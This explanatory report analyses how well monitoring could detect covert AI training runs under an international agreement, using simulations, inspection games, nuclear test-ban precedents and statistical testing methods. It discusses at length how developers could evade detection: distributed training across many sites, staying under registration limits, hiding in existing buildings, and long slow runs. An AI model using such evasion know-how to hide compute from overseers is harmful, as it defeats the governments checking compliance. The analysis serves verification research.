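A developer that expects rules can buy chips or finish a building before monitoring starts. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days to move every cluster above its limit into declared facilities. They also consider phasing this in, starting with sites above 100,000 H100e, to give intelligence services time to build up their search, but they note that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Of 20 million H100e, that would still leave 300,000 untracked.

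How long a covert run lasts depends partly on how fast the rest of the field moves. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A run longer than T would lose to one that started later with better chips, better software or more money. At recent growth rates, T is about 4.5 months. With the slow growth that Rahman assumes under a treaty, it is 740 days.

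At a constant hazard of 0.5 a year, monitors would discover 17% of 4.5-month runs and 64% of 740-day runs. A treaty that slows AI progress makes longer covert runs worthwhile, so it might raise coverage.

However, a developer with more time needs fewer chips. If N chips each perform v FLOP per second, a run of C FLOP takes t = C/(Nv). Suppose the hazard is proportional to the number of chips, h = bN. Then

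ht = bN × C/(Nv) = bC/v

and N cancels out, so a small, slow run has the same chance of discovery as a large, fast one. Real hazards are unlikely to balance so neatly. Where a sensor's sensitivity rises steeply with size, the slow run is harder to detect. Where much of the risk comes from a core team that could talk at any time, it is easier. Rahman expects that some developers, including those training the most capable models, would choose long runs.

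### How one run can use many sites

Many coverage estimates assume that a large run needs a large cluster in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this assumption can fail. One organization can coordinate several distant sites (distributed training), or volunteers can contribute computers with nobody in charge (decentralised training). A covert developer would more plausibly use distributed training, since a project that recruits strangers is hard to keep secret.

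Communication has always been the obstacle to training across separate sites. Chips in an ordinary cluster combine their updates after every batch, which requires extremely fast connections. Epoch AI calculates that combining updates this way over typical home internet connections would take 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average their changes, and they compress what the sites send. This can cut communication about 500-fold, but the developer still needs the chips because the amount of arithmetic does not fall.

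Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used roughly 1,000 times less computation than the largest models. According to Rahman's paper from May 2026, the largest published run using the leading family of methods is Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training, and about 5% of the EU threshold. Because its developers published their results, the run is evidence of what the technology can do, but not of whether such training could be kept secret.

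Epoch AI finds that such runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 21 times the size of Covenant-72B, would come about a year after it. Epoch considers much larger runs technically feasible but doubts that the networks behind them can gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. This doubt mostly concerns networks that have to recruit volunteers and small companies, which a government that already owned the chips would not need to do.

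### What distributed training costs

Measured losses come from small experiments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters over simulated slow connections. When the computers exchanged updates less often, the hardware was working 85% of the time instead of 36%, but the model's perplexity, an error measure, worsened from 18.7 to 28.2. A developer must therefore leave chips idle more of the time or accept a worse model, and the best methods reduce this tradeoff without eliminating it.

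The loss also grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. Extending that trend, it estimates that a run spread across 10,000 sites would need six times the computation of an ordinary run to get the same result.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate the cost at larger scales. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary internet connections, the hardware costs about three times as much as it would in a single cluster. The cost rises from about $31 million at 10²⁵ FLOP to $3.8 billion at 10²⁶, or roughly 120 times as much for ten times the computation. By the simulator's measure of quality, the larger run would produce a model only about as good as a well-planned ordinary run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

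Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies and models up to 300 times as large. Covenant-72B provided a useful check, and it performed at least as well as the simulator predicted. Nobody has tested the predictions at 10²⁵ FLOP or above, and Rahman describes the uncertainty beyond 10²⁶ FLOP as substantial.

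### Smaller signals or more chances of discovery

Splitting a project makes each site harder to detect but gives monitors more sites to find. The table shows both effects for 100,000 H100e, assuming the same sensor as before and an independent chance of finding each site. The last column adds a 1% chance per site, regardless of the site's size, that a neighbor, technician or supplier reports it. The table does not include the extra chips that a divided run would need.

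| Sites | H100e per site | Sensor's chance of detecting each site | At least one site found by the sensor | At least one found by the sensor or a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 3% | 46% | 56% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 25% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 9% | Over 99.9% |

In an estimate based only on satellites and electricity data, splitting the project would always help the developer. If every site also carries even a small risk of detection, splitting the project across many sites hurts the developer. The result therefore depends on the 1% risk assumed for each site, an invented figure that nobody has measured.

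The assumption that each site is detected independently is also doubtful. If all the sites look alike, a sensor that misses one will probably miss the rest. Finding one site may not expose the whole project either. Rahman warns that a regulator might be unable to prove that a small site belongs to a larger run. If only one discovery in three led investigators to the other sites, the chance of exposing the 100-site project would drop from 72% to 35%.

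Chip accounting is more likely to detect a training run if it is distributed, because distributed runs are less efficient and so leave more chips missing from the account. Suppose an account of 20 million H100e has a standard error of 0.5%, or 100,000 H100e. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would detect 100,000 missing H100e 26% of the time. If distributing the run tripled the H100e it needed, the chance of detection would rise to 91%. Rahman considers chip registries especially effective against distributed training for this reason.

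### Will large projects stay visible?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of AI computing, told Transformer that fears about distributed training are overstated because few organizations can afford the hardware, and governments can track those organizations' chip purchases however many buildings the chips are spread across. The article adds that each data center would still be too big to hide, and that connecting small ones would require conspicuous fiber-optic construction. Kryś and colleagues are more worried about detectability, but agree that how much computing power a developer has will still matter.

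*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) disagrees about the trend, arguing that the largest runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Low-communication methods also weaken the argument about fiber, because they are designed to work over ordinary connections. Transformer itself acknowledges that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, needs fewer exchanges between chips than the initial training. A shift toward it would therefore make runs easier to divide.

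The disagreement is partly about the size of the training run. At 10²⁶ FLOP and above, the case that a covert run would be visible looks stronger, because splitting a run across sites is so expensive and nobody has come close to demonstrating it at that scale. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a coverage estimate that assumes one large cluster is hard to defend, because researchers have publicly completed split runs about half that size. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP lies in between, and one successful split run at that scale would settle much of the disagreement.

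### MIRI's registration threshold

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted their limit of 16 H100e outside monitored facilities with distributed training in mind. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross the line by accident. At 50% utilization and in fast 8-bit arithmetic, such a cluster takes about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. (The earlier figure of five years assumed 40% utilization and slower 16-bit arithmetic.)

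They do not claim that monitors could find every cluster of that size. They think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

The original limit was on computing speed and covered chips networked to work together, so it already prohibited a distributed run. But, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains, a developer could keep each site below the limit and deny wrongdoing if inspectors found a site. In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second limit, which covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A site's memory restricts how large a model it can hold.

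MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run at the frontier and requires five times as many sites. With the invented 1% chance that someone reports any given site, going from 20 sites to 100 raises the chance of at least one report from 18% to 63%. Both of MIRI's estimates come from Rahman's simulator, so they share its uncertainty.

MIRI also argues that such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that the developer could not keep them all secret. In Rahman's simulations, runs near the EU threshold need far fewer sites. The argument is therefore most convincing for the largest runs, which were already the most expensive to divide.

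### Why an average can mislead

Suppose that covert developers come in three types, and that monitors detect 80% of the first, 40% of the second and 10% of the third. Overall coverage depends on the mix:

| Share of each type | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.02 | 54% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.05 | 33% |
| All use the best-hidden option | 0.10 | 10% |

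The sensors are the same in every row. If an authority spent its budget on raising the first detection rate from 80% to 95%, it would report an improvement from 54% to about 62% with the first mix. But it would detect no more runs if all developers used the best-hidden option.

Past cases are a poor guide to the mix of covert developers. In the first row, 74% of the detected projects belong to the type that is easiest to detect, compared with 22% of the undetected ones. An authority that assumed future developers would resemble those it had already caught would overestimate the share of projects it would detect.

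### Inspection games

Averages like these treat the developer's choice as fixed, but a developer who knows something about the monitoring will adjust to it. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which one player decides where or when to inspect and the other decides where, when or whether to break the rules. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) worked out how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of suspicious events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests.

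In a simple version, inspectors have three inspections for twelve months, a violation takes one month, and an inspection in that month always detects it. If the inspectors follow a predictable schedule, they will catch nobody. Suppose instead that they inspect each month with a probability equal to the number of inspections left divided by the number of months left. They then have a 3/12 = 25% chance of catching the violator, whichever month the violator chooses, even if the violator sees every earlier inspection.

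The same reasoning applies to where monitors look. Suppose monitors would detect 90% of covert runs at declared data centers if they put all their effort there, and 60% of runs at hidden sites if they put all their effort there instead. Assume also that detection is proportional to effort. If developers are split evenly between the two and never change their plans, monitors get the highest average detection rate, 45%, by watching only the declared centers. But a developer who learned of this would use a hidden site and face no risk of detection. If monitors instead put 40% of their effort into declared centers and 60% into hidden sites, they would detect 36% of runs at each. This is nine percentage points below the 45% average, but it stays the same even if developers learn the plan and move.

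*Inspection games in arms control*, by Avenhaus and co-authors, traces how research on inspection games developed. After the early work, researchers added the statistics of nuclear material accounting. From 1985 they turned to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and to the perceived failures of nuclear inspections in Iraq and North Korea. An inspection game for AI training runs would need payoffs for real developers, which are even harder to estimate than detection rates.

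### When the risk of detection deters

A developer may also decide not to start a covert run. Let G be the gain from an undetected run, L the loss if the monitors catch it, and p the probability of detection. If following the rules is worth zero, the expected value of a covert run is

(1 − p)G − pL

This is negative when G < p(G + L), so detection deters the developer if

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain is four times the loss, p has to exceed 80%, but it only has to exceed 20% if the loss is four times the gain. Larger penalties can therefore substitute for better sensors, at least when someone is able to punish the developer.

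The formula assumes that a developer who is caught gains nothing. If detection comes after training and the developer keeps the model, the expected value is G − pL, and deterrence requires p > G/L. When the gain is larger than the loss, no detection rate is high enough. The deadline in a definition of coverage is therefore especially important for deterrence.

Deterrence depends on how likely the developer thinks detection is, which may differ from the real probability. A company may decide against a covert run because it thinks monitors detect 80% of them when they detect only 40%. An overconfident government may go ahead with one even if monitors detect 90%.

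Successful deterrence can make coverage look worse. In the first mix above, ten covert projects would include five of the easiest type to catch, three of the middle type and two of the hardest, and monitors would miss 4.6 of them on average. If the threat of detection persuaded the developers of four of the easiest projects not to start, monitors would miss only 3.8 of the remaining six on average. But coverage would fall from 54% to 37%, because the remaining developers are harder to catch.

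### Planning for the worst case

Judging the whole system by the 10% it achieves against the best-hidden option is worst-case thinking, though it seems natural if a well-informed developer would choose that option. Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, argue that good verification means avoiding such thinking. They accept that governments cannot ignore worst cases when the stakes are high, as American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities has its own drawbacks, and in their experience the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Krass similarly cautions that verification is not an end in itself.

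For AI, their advice means comparing an agreement with what would happen without one. A system that catches 54% of likely violators and 10% of the most capable may still be much better than no system. The worst case also assumes a developer with unlimited money, full knowledge of the sensors and no disloyal staff, and few real organizations fit that description. An authority that insists on high coverage against such a developer may never sign an agreement.

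Scher and colleagues reply that AI is different because one missed run may be enough to cause a catastrophe. They note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. In their view, the world could not survive a similar record with superintelligence, and its development "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

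If monitors must catch every covert run, they need very high coverage. With 80% coverage and ten independent attempts, the chance of catching all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A 90% chance of catching all ten would require coverage of about 99%. No estimate for any sensor comes close to that against a capable state.

Missing one run may be tolerable if it would produce a model similar to those already in public use, and average coverage is then a reasonable measure. If the run could lead to irreversible harm, the number of attempts and the chance of detecting a run hidden by the best available method matter more. Deterring eight of the ten developers would raise the chance of catching every run that goes ahead from 11% to 64%, if each of the remaining two still had an 80% chance of being detected. But those two would probably be the developers with the best chance of staying hidden.

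## Simulating the whole system and testing the result

Coverage depends on who the covert developers are, what they build and how well the sensors work, and analysts are unsure of all three. A formula can handle two or three types of developer, but when there are dozens of combinations of these factors, it is easier to simulate thousands of covert projects and count how many the monitors would find. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate used this method, called Monte Carlo simulation. Because the simulated projects are based on the analysts' own assumptions, the result needs to be checked against real-world evidence.

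### One simulated project at a time

The program repeats a short procedure:

1. Draw a developer, such as a company or a state, according to how common each type is assumed to be.
2. Draw a project for that developer: the number of chips, the kind of building, and the time it needs before and during training.
3. Add up the detection hazards from all the sensors and draw a date of discovery.
4. Record whether that date falls before the deadline, and when.
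5. Start again with a new developer.

For the date, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

t = −ln(u) / h

where h is the total hazard per year. This is the earlier formula 1 − e^(−ht) in reverse, so over many draws the discovery dates follow that curve. Take a state project in an existing building, with three months of preparation, three months of training and a total hazard of 0.4 a year. If u is 0.62, discovery would come after 14 months, when the project is over, and the program records a miss. If u is 0.90, discovery comes after 3.2 months, in the first week of training.

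Suppose that covert projects come in four kinds, with these invented inputs:

| Project | Share of projects | Hazard per year | Length | Found before training starts | Found before training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, new building | 30% | 1.2 | 21 months | 83% | 88% |
| Company, existing building | 20% | 1.2 | 6 months | 26% | 45% |
| State, new building | 20% | 0.4 | 21 months | 45% | 50% |
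| State, existing building | 30% | 0.4 | 6 months | 10% | 18% |
| All projects | 100% | | | 42% | 51% |

An analyst could calculate these percentages by hand. A simulation of 10,000 projects would usually come within one percentage point of the 51%. Simulation becomes worthwhile when project sizes and durations vary continuously, when sensors share blind spots, or when a backlog of alarms delays inspectors.

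Simulating more projects reduces only the random error of the simulation. If the real hazards were half those in the table, simulating a million projects would give a very precise but wrong estimate.

### Finding the inputs that matter

To see which assumptions drive the result, analysts change one input at a time and run the simulation again. For the example, this gives:

| Input | Range tried | Coverage before training ends |
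|---|---|---|
| All detection hazards | Half to double | 33% to 68% |
| Share of projects in existing buildings | 80% to 20% | 38% to 64% |
| Share of projects run by states | 80% to 20% | 39% to 63% |
| Share of projects invisible to every sensor | 30% to none | 36% to 51% |

Tests of sensors could narrow down only the hazards, in the first row, and the blind spot, in the last. The two inputs in between depend on developers' choices, and together they matter about as much. Changing inputs one at a time also understates the uncertainty. Coverage ranges from about 12% when all four inputs take their unfavorable values to about 88% when all four take their favorable ones.

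The probability of such extremes depends on whether the errors in the inputs are correlated. Suppose three sensors contribute equally to the hazard, and each contribution is equally likely to be half or double the assumed value. All three assumed values are too high one time in eight if the errors are independent, but half the time if the errors share a cause, such as covert sites being smaller than assumed. A program that draws every input separately treats the errors as independent unless its designers specify a correlation, so its final range is too narrow when the errors share a cause.

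Analysts also need to separate chance from uncertainty about the inputs. Chance would affect whether monitors found a particular project even if the inputs were known perfectly, whereas a wrong input affects every project. Programs therefore often use two loops. The outer loop draws a set of inputs, and the inner loop uses them to simulate many projects and calculate the coverage. If the hazards are equally likely to be half the assumed values, correct, or double, the outer loop gives coverages of 33%, 51% and 68%. The average is still 51%, but there is a one-in-three chance that the monitors miss two-thirds of all projects.

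### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project appears to have made the fullest public attempt to estimate what a whole monitoring system would miss. It published the estimate in July 2026 with its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China move their AI chips into data centers that both can audit, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan rather than predicting it. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much a government could hold back.

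The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 0.75%. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of 1.5 million.

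The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, that China cheats competently, and that China has one year to prepare. A longer warning would presumably let China hide more. The estimate also depends on what counts as unambiguous evidence. American analysts might strongly suspect a project of this size, and a government willing to act on suspicion would detect more projects and raise more false alarms.

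Even a small share of 200 million chips is enough for a large training run. At 40% utilization, 200,000 H100e could complete the example run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, and 1.5 million could do it in two days. A treaty meant to prevent every run of that size would fail even at the low end of the estimate. The AI Futures Project is concerned with whether a hidden project could overtake the open ones, which is harder. In the branch of the scenario where China tries this, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, while the open projects use about 100 million for AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

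#### Chips located and projects found

Several of the published percentages seem to measure coverage. Astral Codex Ten reports that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan for a podcast, say that about 99% of AI-relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that owners could declare. Neither figure is the probability of finding a covert project, because monitors could locate 98.5% of the world's chips without knowing where the rest are or whether anyone is using them.

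A figure of 98.5% for existing chips worldwide does not imply "at least 98.5% of China's chips", as Astral Codex Ten infers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025, which implies that China had about 2 million H100e in total, or roughly a tenth of the world's capacity. If China still had a tenth when an agreement began, hiding 1.4% of the world's capacity would mean hiding 14% of its own.

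The 1.5 million H100e is the amount diverted before any later detection. The group has mostly estimated the chance of detection in words rather than numbers. One member has written that monitors would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100e even without new technology, though the group is less sure of this than of its conclusion that none would remain hidden by 2040. That conclusion relies on better lie detectors and on ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data.

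The only number the scenario gives is the probability that a covert project both stays undetected and progresses fast enough. According to a passage quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, that probability is below 10%. We can infer little from it about the share of projects that monitors miss. The probability would be 7.5% if monitors missed half of covert projects and 15% of those progressed fast enough, but also if monitors missed 10% and 75% of those did. Monitors detect 50% of projects in the first case and 90% in the second.

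The record of secret weapons programs offers a rough comparison. Six known programs gave a discovery hazard of 0.16 a year, which means a ten-year project has an 80% chance of being discovered. Adding two hypothetical programs that nobody found halved the hazard and lowered the ten-year chance to 55%. It is therefore plausible that discovery is "very likely" for a project that must run for a decade, but the historical record does not establish this. The record offers much less reassurance about a project that needs only a year.

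#### Objections to the estimate

In a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project calls its modeling of covert projects its current best guess. Its members had different intuitions while they were writing, and they expect that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

Much of the public criticism concerns inputs. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post argues that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use and does not recall the supplement addressing this. If half of the hidden chips failed every five years (an invented rate), a project that began with 1.5 million H100e would have 375,000 left after ten years. Replacing the failed chips would give monitors new chances to detect the project. The same reader estimates, without a calculation, that espionage would have an over 70% chance of exposing a covert project, but in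 a different scenario where governments have dismantled the factories that make AI chips.

Another reader objects that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, in which case 0.75% of the world's chips could be more than enough. The group answers that ideas, unlike chips, can leak to a covert project, so the plan restricts research on algorithms and lets most progress come from adding chips. The model's conclusions therefore depend on how well governments can slow research, which is harder to monitor than hardware.

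A third objection concerns motives. The group reasons that a covert project with less than a 10% chance of success would not be worth attempting. A reader of its blog replies that China might see slowing American progress as a goal in itself, and could join the agreement and cheat on it with little to lose. If so, a simulation that includes only developers who expect to succeed would have too few covert projects. It would then underestimate the expected number of missed projects, even if the chance of detecting each one stayed the same.

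Modeling does not always produce a clear result. A member of the AI Futures Project considered a covert project with 100,000 chips in a world without chip factories and wrote that the outcome was not obvious, even with the group's models of AI progress and hidden sites.

### How nuclear monitors checked their simulations

Seismologists have simulated a global detection system and then compared the simulation with real events. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, along with stations that listen for sound in the air and oceans and stations that sample the air for radioactive material. (The account below relies on general historical and technical knowledge of the network.)

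To predict what the seismic stations can detect, a program places an imaginary explosion at one point on a map. It calculates how strong the waves would be at each station and compares this with the usual ground noise there to get the station's probability of detecting the explosion. It then calculates the chance that at least three stations detect the explosion, since one or two are usually not enough to locate it. The program raises the size of the explosion until that chance reaches 90%, records the size on the map and moves to the next point.

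The three-station rule makes the system less sensitive. If five stations each have an independent 70% chance of detecting an explosion (an invented figure), at least one detects it 99.8% of the time, but three or more do so only 84% of the time. But the rule removes most of the false alarms that local noise causes at single stations.

The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) anywhere in the world. In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that it could reliably detect explosions of 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. A follow-up report in 2012 put the threshold well below one kiloton worldwide. Both figures apply to explosions in direct contact with the surrounding rock, which transmits the waves efficiently.

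Real explosions support these claims. Between 1998 and 2000, scientists set off three 100-ton chemical explosions in tunnels at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. They knew the time, place and size of each, so they could use the recordings to calibrate distant stations. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and most estimates put the yield below one kiloton. More than 20 of the network's seismic stations detected the test, although the network was little more than half complete. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada measured radioactive xenon consistent with the test.

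The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. That record alone is weak evidence, because a system with a 39% miss rate would still have a 5% chance of detecting all six. Most of the statistical evidence comes from earthquakes, which produce waves of many sizes in many places every day. Dense local networks record small earthquakes that the global network may miss.

Seismologists can even estimate how many earthquakes are missing from a catalog. In most regions, the number of earthquakes rises about tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude. If a catalog has 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above, it should have about 10,000 of magnitude 3 and above. If it has only 4,000, it is missing about 60% of them. Nobody knows of a similar rule for data centers, so a count of 100 large sites is not enough to estimate how many small ones there should be.

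Detecting an event is also easier than identifying it. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had conducted a nuclear test near its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. The monitoring network had been sensitive enough to detect a small event, but seismologists needed further analysis to conclude that it was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, roughly 100 km from the site.

AI monitors could imitate part of this by checking, each time a company legally opens a new data center, whether their sensors would have found it without the announcement. But a detection map for data centers would need regular recalibration because, unlike the physics of an explosion, the power and hardware needed for a training run change from year to year.

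### Seven inspections or three

Even with better measurements, governments still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of seven suspicious events a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered at most three inspections.

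An invented example shows how much the difference might have mattered. Suppose seismologists record 60 events a year that they cannot identify, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test. Seven inspections would have a 47% chance of catching at least one test, and three would have a 23% chance. If better seismographs cut the unidentified events from 60 to 30, with all five tests still among them, three inspections would have a 43% chance, almost as high as seven had before.

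In 1962 Project Vela, an American research program on detecting nuclear tests, found fewer Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than experts had assumed, so the United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded. But seismologists could not say whether a 47% chance of catching a violator was high enough to sign a treaty, or why 23% was too low. Legislators who distrusted any agreement wanted more inspections, and Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as potential spies.

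### Rediscovering known sites

Monitors can test themselves on data centers they already know about, even if they don't know the total number of covert runs. In a hold-out test, one team removes some known sites from the records, and a second team that has not seen those records searches for data centers. The share of the removed sites that the second team finds is an estimate of sensitivity.

If the second team finds 15 of 20 removed sites, its measured sensitivity is 75%. With only 20 sites, the 95% range runs from about 51% to 91%. The larger problem is that the sites are known because someone was able to find them. Suppose 15 of the 20 are above 50 MW, and the team finds 14 of those but only one of the five smaller ones. If 80% of covert sites are small, the expected coverage is

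0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 20% = 35%.

The detection rates for each size are therefore more useful than the overall 75%. Even these rates may be too high, because the operators of the 20 known sites had no reason to avoid attention.

The second team also must not already know the answers. Analysts who follow the industry remember where the big data centers are. Software may have been trained on images of the same buildings, and an AI model may have been trained on the press releases. One way to avoid this problem is to freeze the list of suspected sites on a certain date. If journalists, courts or companies later reveal data centers by other means, the testers can check how many were already on the list.

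The closest thing to a public test of this kind for data centers is Joshua Clymer's trial of a satellite classifier on known sites, but it measured only one piece of software. No one appears to have published a test in which a whole team with images, electricity data and business records had to find known sites without being told where they were. SatVu claims that thermal images reveal new data centers before their operators announce them. That would be easy to check if the company published a dated list of its predictions, including the wrong ones.

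### Planting targets

In a seeded test, the authority creates the target. It might have a trusted contractor run a training job in a declared data center, or install a cluster in an ordinary building, without telling the monitors. The testers know exactly what is there, and they can choose kinds of targets that are not on any list.

Airports use this method. Undercover teams try to carry fake weapons through security, and X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. In tests reported in 2015, undercover American teams got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Counting the weapons that screeners had confiscated would not have shown how many they missed.

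A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of n detections in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If monitoring detects the project in all 30 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 9.5%, so the result is still compatible with missing about one project in ten. For n trials with no misses, the bound is approximately 3/n.

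| Trials | Misses | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 2 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Testers would need about 300 trials with no misses to support a claim of 99% coverage. The trials would also have to resemble real covert projects and differ from each other. Thirty copies of one disguised job provide little more evidence than one trial, because a classifier that detects the first will probably detect the rest.

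Cost limits the number of trials. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a cluster of 10,000 chips costs about $310 million, so 30 test sites would cost over $9 billion unless the testers moved the same chips between sites or simulated their heat and power use with cheaper equipment. Test jobs inside a declared data center are far cheaper. Renting 1,000 chips for a day at $2 per chip-hour (an invented price) would cost $48,000, so 30 jobs would cost less than $1.5 million.

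How often testers plant targets can change the result. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Monitors who see a planted run every week may likewise be more alert than monitors who have found nothing in five years. If so, a test with frequent planted runs would overestimate the share of real runs that monitors would detect. Planting runs permanently, though, might keep the monitors alert.

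Seeded tests can also check a simulation. The invented simulation above predicts that monitors find 51% of projects before training ends. Suppose testers planted 30 projects with the same mix of developers and buildings, and the monitors found only six. The prediction would almost certainly be wrong, because if each project had a 51% chance of being found, monitors would find six or fewer in less than one in a thousand such tests. The testers could then look at when and why monitors missed each project, and correct the inputs that caused the error.

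For AI, only laboratory versions exist, such as Rahman and Tajdari's small tests of their own classifier on disguises they designed. No government or company appears to have published a seeded test of a whole monitoring system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) that controls the test plan and must publish negative findings. It cites Project Vela as a model. The author works on verification and so has an interest in funding for such research, but having someone other than the system's designers control the tests would address the main weakness of the existing ones.

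### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many sites exist. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that satellite analysts list 40 data centers and electricity analysts, working separately, list 30, and that 12 sites are on both lists. The electricity analysts found 12 of the satellite team's 40 sites, so their sensitivity appears to be 30%. If their 30 sites are 30% of the total, the total is 100. In general,

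estimated total = size of list A × size of list B / number on both lists

= 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different sites, so the combined coverage is 58%. About 42 sites are on neither list.

The overlap of 12 is small and could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 97, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129. The 58 listed sites could therefore be from 45% to 89% of the total.

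Mistakes in matching the lists also distort the estimate. One list may name a site after its developer and the other after the company that rents it. If analysts fail to recognize three of the 12 shared sites, they see an overlap of nine, count 61 different sites, and estimate a total of 133. Coverage then appears to be 46% instead of 58%.

#### When both lists favor conspicuous sites

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make a site more likely to be on the other. Large data centers violate this assumption, because they are easier to find both in satellite images and in electricity data. The following invented population of 200 sites produces almost exactly the same lists as before:

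| Sites | Number | On the satellite list | On the electricity list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 28 | 16 | 11.2 |
| Inconspicuous | 160 | 12 | 14 | 1.05 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12.25 |

The analysts again see lists of 40 and 30 sites with an overlap of about 12, so they again estimate a total of about 100 and a coverage of 58%. The true coverage is 58 out of 200, or 29%. The analysts could not detect this error from the three numbers alone. Conspicuous sites supply nearly all of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

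Splitting the sites by size before using the formula gives the correct totals if each overlap equals its expected value. The estimate is 28 × 16 / 11.2 = 40 for the large, conspicuous sites and 12 × 14 / 1.05 = 160 for the small, inconspicuous ones. The estimate is less reliable for the small sites, which monitors most need to count, because the actual overlap has to be a whole number. If one small site is on both lists, the estimate for that group is 168. If two are, it is 84, and if none are, the formula gives no answer.

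Lists can also overlap too little. If the satellite team searches mainly in the north of a country and the electricity team mainly in the south, few sites will appear on both lists. The formula will then overestimate the total number of sites and underestimate coverage.

With a third list, statisticians can estimate how strongly any two lists depend on each other, because the known sites fall into seven groups according to which lists they are on. Estimating the number of sites on none of the lists still requires an assumption about how all three lists depend on each other, and assumptions that fit the seven groups equally well can give very different totals.

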